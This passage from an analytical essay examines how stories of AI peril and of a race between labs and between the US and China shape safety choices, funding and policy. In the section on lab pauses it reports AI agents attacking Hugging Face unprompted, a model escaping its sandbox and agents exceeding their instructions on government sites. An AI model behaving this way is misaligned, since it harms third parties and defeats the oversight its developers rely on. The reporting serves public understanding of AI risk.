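With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3, but it gets the same payoff from letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.6), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity rises to 0.8 and neither team gets any better at building AI, letting the leader win at the same level of safety is worth only 0.1 to the follower, and overtaking becomes attractive. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.25, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 percent.

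A race story can do this kind of damage by portraying the rival as someone who must not be allowed to win, or by making the rival seem closer than it is. If a false rumour convinced the leader that its lead was 0.1 instead of 0.2, the leader would halve its safety again, to 0.125.

### Adding fear of the technology

The model fixes the value of a disaster at 0, so it has no separate variable for how a story makes people more afraid of AI itself. The following extension is only an illustration and is not in the paper.

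Suppose a disaster costs every team d, so that its value falls from 0 to −d. Overtaking is now worth (s − Δ) − d(1 − s + Δ) to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) − d(1 − s). The two are equal when

s = Δ(1 + d)/e,

again with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, a d of 1 brings the leader's safety back from 0.25 to 0.5. Fear of the technology slows the race, and fear of the rival speeds it up.

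A story that doubled both 1 + d and e would leave safety unchanged. Many stories about AI combine the fear that superintelligence could kill everyone, which is a reason to slow down, with the fear that a reckless competitor is about to build it, which is a reason to hurry.

Only the follower's fear matters in this formula, because the leader's safety depends on what would tempt the follower to overtake. If the leader is afraid but its rival isn't, the leader still can't be more careful without losing its place. A lab that believes its own warnings therefore has good reason to repeat them to its competitors.

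### The danger of knowing too much

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which teams know no one's capability, not even their own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which all teams know every team's capability. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 0.8, with each team's capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With three teams | With five teams |
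|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Only their own | 63.0% | 71.2% | 80.2% |
| Everybody's | 58.7% | 68.8% | 79.2% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will take large risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut corners to stay ahead. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how strong the enmity between them is and how much capability matters compared with risk-taking.

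Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster too. In this example, when everyone knows everything, a third team raises that risk from about 59 to 69 percent, even though it is no more reckless than the others.

The finding about information doesn't mean that labs should hide their progress, because the model doesn't include agreements between teams. Real labs could make agreements, and they would then need information about each other to check that everyone was complying.

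The model also treats the race as a single contest with one prize, whereas labs have so far sold similar products within months of each other and earned money along the way. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although real customers may prefer a safer product. It also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and that all teams feel the same enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention varying enmity and uncertain information as possible refinements. The formulas are useful for seeing the direction of a change's effect, but the percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured a lab's enmity.

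In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord uses a different simple model to argue that a race to the bottom on safety is unlikely, because the competitors have better options. One is to decide at random who drops out. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, racing is worth 0.25 to the leader and 0.05 to the follower. If they tossed a coin and the loser dropped out, the winner would have no reason to skimp on safety. Each team could expect 0.6, the average of 1 for winning the toss and 0.2 for losing it. Both would be better off, as long as the loser stayed out and nobody else joined the race.

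### Why worried people founded labs

People who fear AI but start AI companies usually argue that someone else will build powerful AI anyway, so refusing to work on it only leaves the job to people who care less about the danger. Amodei made a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

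DeepMind, founded in 2010, is the weakest example of the pattern. Co-founder Shane Legg said in a 2011 interview that he considered AI the greatest risk of this century, just ahead of an engineered disease. Elon Musk, an early investor, told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on a possibly dangerous technology, not to make a profit. But the founders had set out to build general AI because of what it could do, and they also took money from investors with more ordinary motives. Fear of AI probably helped DeepMind raise money, but it seems less likely that the company would never have existed without that fear.

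OpenAI is a much clearer case. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Three months later he emailed Musk that he thought people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In June he proposed a lab that would aim to create the first general AI and treat safety as a basic requirement. OpenAI opened that December.

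The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. They are better evidence than a press release because Altman was not writing for the public. But he was trying to win over a rich man known to fear AI, and may have chosen his arguments to suit. The emails therefore show which story seemed likely to persuade Musk, but not whether Altman would have started a lab without it.

They also show that enmity, in the model's terms, was high, and that fear of a rival mattered at least as much as fear of the technology. Believing that AI might kill everyone is a reason to start another lab only if one also thinks that Google would handle it worse. In 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis might use general AI to create a dictatorship.

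OpenAI's founders saw this danger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the company's charter, which expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. This is close to Ord's idea of dropping out. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival meets the description, and a company that distrusts its rivals will rarely conclude that one of them does.

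Some OpenAI staff came to distrust the company. Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left to start Anthropic because they wanted a company that more clearly put safety first. In this case, a story of peril led directly to a new and very strong competitor.

Musk did something similar in 2023. He signed the pause letter in March and announced a new lab of his own, xAI, in July.

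These cases can mislead because they include only worried people who founded labs. Others heard the same warnings and responded differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute campaigns for a halt, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely. Fear of AI alone doesn't turn people into competitors, but it seems to when they also believe that nobody can stop the technology and that they would handle it better than whoever is currently ahead.

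### Does a careful newcomer make things safer?

Whether a careful newcomer reduces the risk of disaster depends on how the other labs respond, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the existing labs together have a 20 percent risk of causing a disaster, and a newcomer with a 10 percent risk has a 30 percent chance of winning the race. If the others carry on as before, the total risk falls to 17 percent (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20). But if the newcomer makes them hurry and their risk rises to 25 percent, the total becomes 20.5 percent (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 25), which is higher than if the newcomer had stayed out.

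Amodei believes Anthropic has had the opposite effect on its rivals. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a lab shows that a responsible practice works and competitors copy it to avoid losing staff or customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

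This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the head of the company that benefits from the conclusion, and rivals may show interest in a practice without changing much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff.

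Amodei also admits a tension in his strategy. A leading lab has more influence on other labs' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and is drawing its rivals into both. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how safe the best practices are, and Mowshowitz considers them "woefully inadequate". The case for being in front is even weaker if Amodei is right that a lab can also lead by example from second place.

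The claim that someone else will build AI also becomes truer each time someone acts on it by starting a lab. In 2015 Altman could point to Google. A few years later Anthropic's founders could point to Google and OpenAI, and anyone starting a lab today can point to all three. Each founder may have judged the situation correctly and still made it harder for the next one to stay out.

### How money rewards speed

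A lab founded for safety reasons needs as much computing power as any other. OpenAI was created partly because of a story about the danger of leaving AI to one rich company. In December 2018 Musk, who had already left OpenAI's board, warned in an email that it would need billions of dollars a year to matter next to Google. The following year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, another rich company, to keep up.

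Investors can also make the race closer by financing several competitors at once, as they did with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in early 2026. In the model, funding only the leader would lengthen its lead and let it be more careful. If funding helps followers catch up, the lead shrinks and the leader's safety falls in proportion.

Delaying a release is expensive for a lab that has promised to pay for computing power. If Anthropic, which has commitments of about $900 billion, holds back a model for three months, the revenue arrives later but many of the bills are still due on schedule. These bills put pressure on a lab to release its next product even if it doesn't believe any story about superintelligence.

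Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes ordinary competition between labs. A lab that loses customers early may not survive, so it has reason to spend its research money on winning market share rather than on safety. Safety research also tends to help competitors who did not pay for it. Trout works for a company that insures AI and recommends insurance as part of the remedy, but the reasoning applies to many young industries. It is also the main alternative to the claim that stories drive the race, since labs might compete just as hard if nobody had ever mentioned extinction or a decisive lead.

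A lab with plenty of customers could relax a little if it faced only ordinary competition, but not if it believed that the first superintelligence would decide everything. Anthropic's 2023 investor presentation appealed to that belief by forecasting that the makers of the best models would soon be impossible to catch. So commercial pressure and the race story may be hard to separate partly because labs have used the story to raise money.

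The share sales of 2026 added to the competition. In June, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to list first, hoping to gain an advantage with investors. It also noted that Anthropic had recently dropped a key safety pledge even as it called for a slowdown. After the listing, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that critics thought public shareholders would test the company's promise to put safety before commercial success.

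Amodei has conceded much of the underlying point. He wrote in September that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom and make every risk of AI more acute. He was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He wrote that this had begun at Anthropic and across the industry, and that if left unchecked it "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

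### The labs that slowed down

No major lab publicly paused its training in response to the 2023 letter. Amodei now says a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

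OpenAI was the first lab to pause training. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and covered only some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards.

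In September Altman told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Two weeks later the company acted on its own and halted training of its latest models. It had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

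On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

A company that cared only about winning would not have done these things, so they are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that labs can't stop racing. They are weaker evidence about the effect of stories. OpenAI acted after its own systems had misbehaved, and those incidents would have alarmed its engineers even if nobody had written about extinction. The company also had other reasons. Lawmakers were demanding action, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after the delay. OpenAI was also so short of computing power in September that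 it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

The pauses were also short. The September pause ended on 1 October, less than two weeks after it began, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

### Anthropic's pledge to pace itself

Anthropic's position changed over six months. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic's peers around the world would have to agree and someone would have to enforce the agreement. In September Amodei called for "pacing", by which he meant continuing to train models but taking enough time to make them safe. At that point, the only step Anthropic had committed to taking on its own was to give outside evaluators access similar to that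 of employees.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. The delay is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that fear of future AI, rather than a recent accident, can slow a lab down, although the summer's incidents had clearly influenced Amodei's thinking.

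Along with delaying its next Claude model, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment (making AI behave as people intend) and related projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

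Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. For a lab with a three-month lead, it would be about half of that lead. But the delay is modest compared with the recent acceleration. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace continued, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks (46 × 2). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) also reports that the delay applies only to pretraining, not to the rest of Anthropic's research and development.

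The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. One day's movement can have many causes, and some shareholders may have thought the delay too short to matter. Still, the rise is some evidence against the view that public investors will always force a lab to go faster.

A lab that slows down risks being overtaken unless its competitors slow down too. By late 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a general slowdown, so each lab had at least some reason to think the other shared its fear. In the extended model, a leading lab can do more for safety when its competitors share its fear. But every serious competitor would have to share it, including those that have not called for a slowdown.

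American competition law is another obstacle. If rival firms agree to produce less, a court may rule the agreement illegal, even if they did it for safety. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit can deter labs from cooperating, and suggests that Congress or the regulators clarify what is allowed. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024. Amodei's November essay proposed a law imposing speed limits on every frontier lab, which would remove the need for a private agreement.

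### The charge of racing in private

On 18 November, the evening before Anthropic's shares began trading, Max Tegmark called it "the most guilty of all the AI companies". He charged that the company races in private towards the self-improving AI it warns about in public, and boasts to prospective investors that this is its "competitive advantage". The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) sets out evidence for this charge. Tegmark and the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, had signed a statement against the company with other prominent people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of xAI.

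The institute's best evidence that Anthropic talks differently in public and in private is the company's 2023 investor presentation, which described a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". That same year, Anthropic publicly warned that using advanced AI in AI research could make catastrophe more likely. The institute also accuses the company of abandoning promises to pause unsafe development when it revised its safety policy in 2026.

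Much of the other evidence was public. Anthropic said in 2026 that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It told investors in its prospectus that it might "imminently" reach the level of AI-driven acceleration that its policy treats as dramatic, and it invited METR to examine its internal data. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as warning about self-improving AI while working to build it. There is therefore stronger evidence that the labs are racing than that they are hiding it.

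David Sacks made a similar accusation from the opposite side in the same week. He argued that Anthropic was racing towards self-improving AI faster than anyone, according to Direct Message News.

Amodei gave something like a reply on the first day of trading, in a CNBC interview that Huamani quotes. He compared AI's help in building AI to a car that can suddenly go 200 miles per hour when its driver is used to 60. He said Anthropic had decided to drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models in the right way. By that comparison, the company was still moving 50% faster than before. METR's estimate, made before the delay to the next model, would put Anthropic at about 120 on the same scale.

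He answered the charge more fully in his November essay. He denied that the race to the top meant hurrying to finish a safe AI before competitors finished a dangerous one, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Aguirre had demanded that the company immediately end its pursuit of self-improving AI and push for a law requiring its competitors to do the same. Twelve days later, Amodei proposed a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

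Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely, finds that it sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. The next test will come in January, when its competitors may have new models. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if Anthropic's safety work has not progressed enough by then.

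## How the story of a race between the United States and China directs money and policy

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported the idea. A reporter asked President Trump about it the day after Amodei's call. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

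Trump was applying to countries the reasoning that led some people worried about AI to found AI labs. By this reasoning, if China will build powerful AI anyway, the main danger is that it gets there first, and every month of delay increases that danger. More frightening accounts of the technology therefore strengthen the case for hurrying.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more careful version of this argument in a 2024 essay. He wanted the United States to build a large lead so that it could later give up part of it to work on safety. This fits the race model, in which a leader with a longer lead can take more precautions. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the plan would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first and the American government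 then used its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety.

### The missile gap

The United States once spent heavily to close a missile gap that didn't exist. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. These figures were estimates of what Soviet factories could produce, and nobody in Washington knew how many missiles Soviet leaders had ordered.

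By August 1960 the agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961, and their estimates roughly matched their interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of any new American missiles, expected about 200. The CIA expected about 150. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected about 50.

High estimates also suited people outside the armed forces. John F. Kennedy used the "missile gap" against the Republicans in the 1960 election, and companies that built missiles stood to win contracts. Even the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the story by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, which made his country seem much stronger than it was.

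American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians now put the number at four, at a time when the United States already had several dozen.

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he could find no missile gap. The administration still increased the defence budget by 15 percent in its first year, partly because of a crisis over Berlin, and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based long-range missiles. McNamara said that year that the country would have built fewer if it had known the Soviet plans, and that the Soviet Union had expanded its own forces partly in response. The Soviet total passed the American one around 1970.

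A gap in AI is easier to measure than a gap in missiles, because anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models. But working out a government's intentions from its capabilities is as hard as it was in 1958.

### Is China racing?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. Countries that race may neglect safety, and the winner may gain too much power. Talk of a race can do damage even when nobody is racing, because it makes governments suspicious of each other, discourages open discussion of risks and may start a real one.

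*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) went further. It examines the strong version of the race story, in which AI speeds up AI research until the leader can never be caught and can turn its lead into lasting power over other countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing for such a lead is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

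Much of the evidence comes from Chinese policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, is about getting factories, hospitals and other users to adopt AI, and mentions neither general AI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build superintelligence would probably require. The article's writer has worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on this subject, so it isn't an independent check on his view, but readers can check the plans themselves.

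American documents are much more direct about the race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire general AI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title.

There is still a good case that China is competing hard. In 2017 its government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that in April 2025 Xi Jinping told senior officials that AI was "a strategic technology" and that the country had to master advanced chips and basic software. He also warned them of unprecedented risks.

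Chinese institutions have committed money to these goals. Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, list an $8 billion national AI fund, an $11 billion technology fund at a state-owned bank and a three-year, $52 billion plan by the technology company Alibaba. They also cite private AI investment of $109.1 billion in the United States in 2024, nearly 12 times China's, which implies about $9 billion for China. The two state-backed funds together are worth about twice that, although they will spend the money over several years and not all of it on AI. Comparing private investment alone therefore understates China's effort.

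China's models are also close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap for open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A short gap makes it more believable that China could win a race, but a company can also stay three months behind by selling good products and learning from its rivals. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo accusing Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

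Some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established firms with that aim, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have said they want to build general AI. But Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The military rivalry is the hardest part of the race story to dismiss. In 2022 Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent weapons, and American forces already use AI to help select targets. This competition doesn't depend on superintelligence. Two critics of the race metaphor argue in Lawfare that countries steadily accumulate dangerous military AI abilities with no finish line, and that rivals quickly copy what others learn.

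Strong evidence shows that China is competing with the United States for customers, chips and military strength. The evidence that its government is racing to be first to superintelligence is weak, though a secret programme wouldn't appear in public documents. Rendall and colleagues warn that China's plans might change if its leaders come to believe that America is racing, as do the Cambridge essays described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

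### Stargate and the Pentagon

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The same day, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate. They said the venture would spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately, and would secure American leadership in AI.

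The partners had nowhere near $500 billion available. Musk, who was suing OpenAI and ran a rival lab, immediately said they didn't have the money. In August 2025 SoftBank's finance chief admitted that the project was behind schedule. A month later the partners announced five more sites and said planned investment had passed $400 billion, but they gave no total for what they had already spent. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would buy about $40 billion of Nvidia chips, equal to 8 percent of the $500 billion, for the first site, in Abilene, Texas.

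The race story probably didn't create Stargate. In March 2024, ten months before the White House announcement, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data centre with the same name. OpenAI needed the computing power anyway. Presenting the project as a national contest may have helped more with things only governments can provide, such as quick permits and access to electricity.

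OpenAI had less success when it used the story to ask for public money. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Companies that sell to the armed forces did better. Wang and Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, both argued that the Pentagon had to spend more on AI because of China. The Pentagon's yearly budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million contract, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon might have bought more AI anyway as the technology improved. An extra $1 billion a year is tiny compared with the $251 billion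 that the four biggest technology companies spent on lasting assets in 2024. The race story therefore can't have directed much of the boom's money through the defence budget.

The story of a race with China has also guided some private investors. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which he had said America needed to beat China. The publication Transformer put the fund at more than $1.5 billion.

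### The same race, opposite rules

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Some officials involved believed that general AI might arrive soon and that the first country to build it would gain a permanent advantage. If so, delaying China by even a year could be worth a great deal.

Amodei has supported tighter controls on chip exports, warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily". Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. He thought it better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

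Each company's position fits its commercial interests. Export controls weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors and reduce the number of customers Nvidia can sell to. Both companies may sincerely believe their arguments. But the story of a race can be used to argue both for and against selling chips to China, so it can't explain which policy a government chooses.

The United States has at times restricted sales of AI chips to China and at other times allowed them. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that national security experts objected when the Trump administration, around the time of its "Winning the Race" plan, decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China. The government later allowed conditional sales of the more powerful H200. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not been racing consistently either.

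Controls meant to settle the rivalry can also intensify it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which the United States takes harsher measures to slow Chinese AI and China looks for ways to pressure the United States in return, possibly over Taiwan.

### China as an argument against regulation

American technology companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation since before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring companies to test powerful models for safety before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the government's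 AI Action Plan, and cited competition with it as a reason for policies ranging from faster construction to looser copyright rules.

The argument is sometimes sound, since a rule that burdened American labs heavily but barely improved safety would mainly help their rivals. But the people who use it rarely estimate how long a rule would delay the labs. A safety test that delayed each model by two weeks would use up about a sixth of a three-month lead, if the delays did not accumulate from one model to the next. A company might be able to avoid some of that delay by running the test while it prepared the product for sale.

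The argument that regulation would help China does not always decide policy, either. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but mainly on the grounds that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how they were used. In 2025 lobbyists and advertising campaigns called for a ban on new state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would let China get ahead, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

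### Does race talk change people's minds?

Few experiments have tested this. The most relevant is in Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), which surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone read that the United States and China were beginning an arms race in military AI. One group read nothing more. Another read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, a third read that the arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a fourth read an appeal to use AI for the good of all humanity.

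Participants then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant losing some American advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. Most of the messages barely changed their answers, but the warning about war reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent.

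This suggests that a story of peril can weaken support for racing when the race itself is the danger. The survey doesn't show the effect of the race story, because even the comparison group had read that an arms race was beginning. A proper test would describe the same advances in AI to all participants and mention China to only half of the participants. The survey also predates ChatGPT and asked about weapons, so it provides little evidence about support for safety tests on commercial models.

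### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI became a bigger subject each time. At their May summit in Beijing, they set up a Board of Trade for less sensitive goods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* noted that the board left out AI, advanced chips and export controls.

The September summit in Washington came less than two weeks after Trump rejected a slowdown. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which they would call "super intelligence" at Trump's suggestion, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". But it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would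 have to tell the other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

Here the two governments treated danger as shared, the opposite of its role in the race story. If an AI system escapes its makers' control or helps a terrorist, both countries may suffer, so each has a reason to warn the other. But the old approach continued. A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

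Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. They did agree to establish "minimum guardrails", and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting.

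The most specific result came out a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). This understanding is much broader but vaguer than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. "Involved" could mean choosing each target or approving a list of a thousand, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks.

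None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. The Cold War hotline didn't limit missiles either. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war, and did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

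## When safety warnings are believed

The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to open will help only if each government believes what the other reports. Either government might suspect the other of reporting a dangerous AI system just to slow down its rival's labs. The public has a similar problem with AI companies, which know more than anyone else about their models but also profit from selling them.

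### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative. For example, a driver who asks a passenger for directions will usually get an honest answer, because both want to reach the same place. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that listeners learn less from cheap talk the more the speaker's interests differ from their own.

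A costly signal is a sacrifice that a speaker would be unlikely to make if they did not believe their own message. If someone tells the neighbours that the river will flood, the warning alone is cheap talk, but selling their own house at a loss and moving uphill is a costly signal.

A made-up example shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose a listener thinks a new AI system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. A disinterested expert would warn about 80 of the dangerous systems and 90 of the safe ones. Of those 170 warnings, 80 would be right, so a listener who hears one should put the danger at 47 percent.

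A company that benefits when its product seems powerful might warn just as often in the dangerous cases (80 of 100), but it might also warn in 540 of the 900 safe ones. Only 80 of its 620 warnings would be right, so a warning should raise belief in the danger only from 10 to 13 percent. An employee might resign in protest in 20 of the dangerous cases and 9 of the safe ones. Since 20 of those 29 resignations would be in dangerous cases, a resignation should raise belief to 69 percent.

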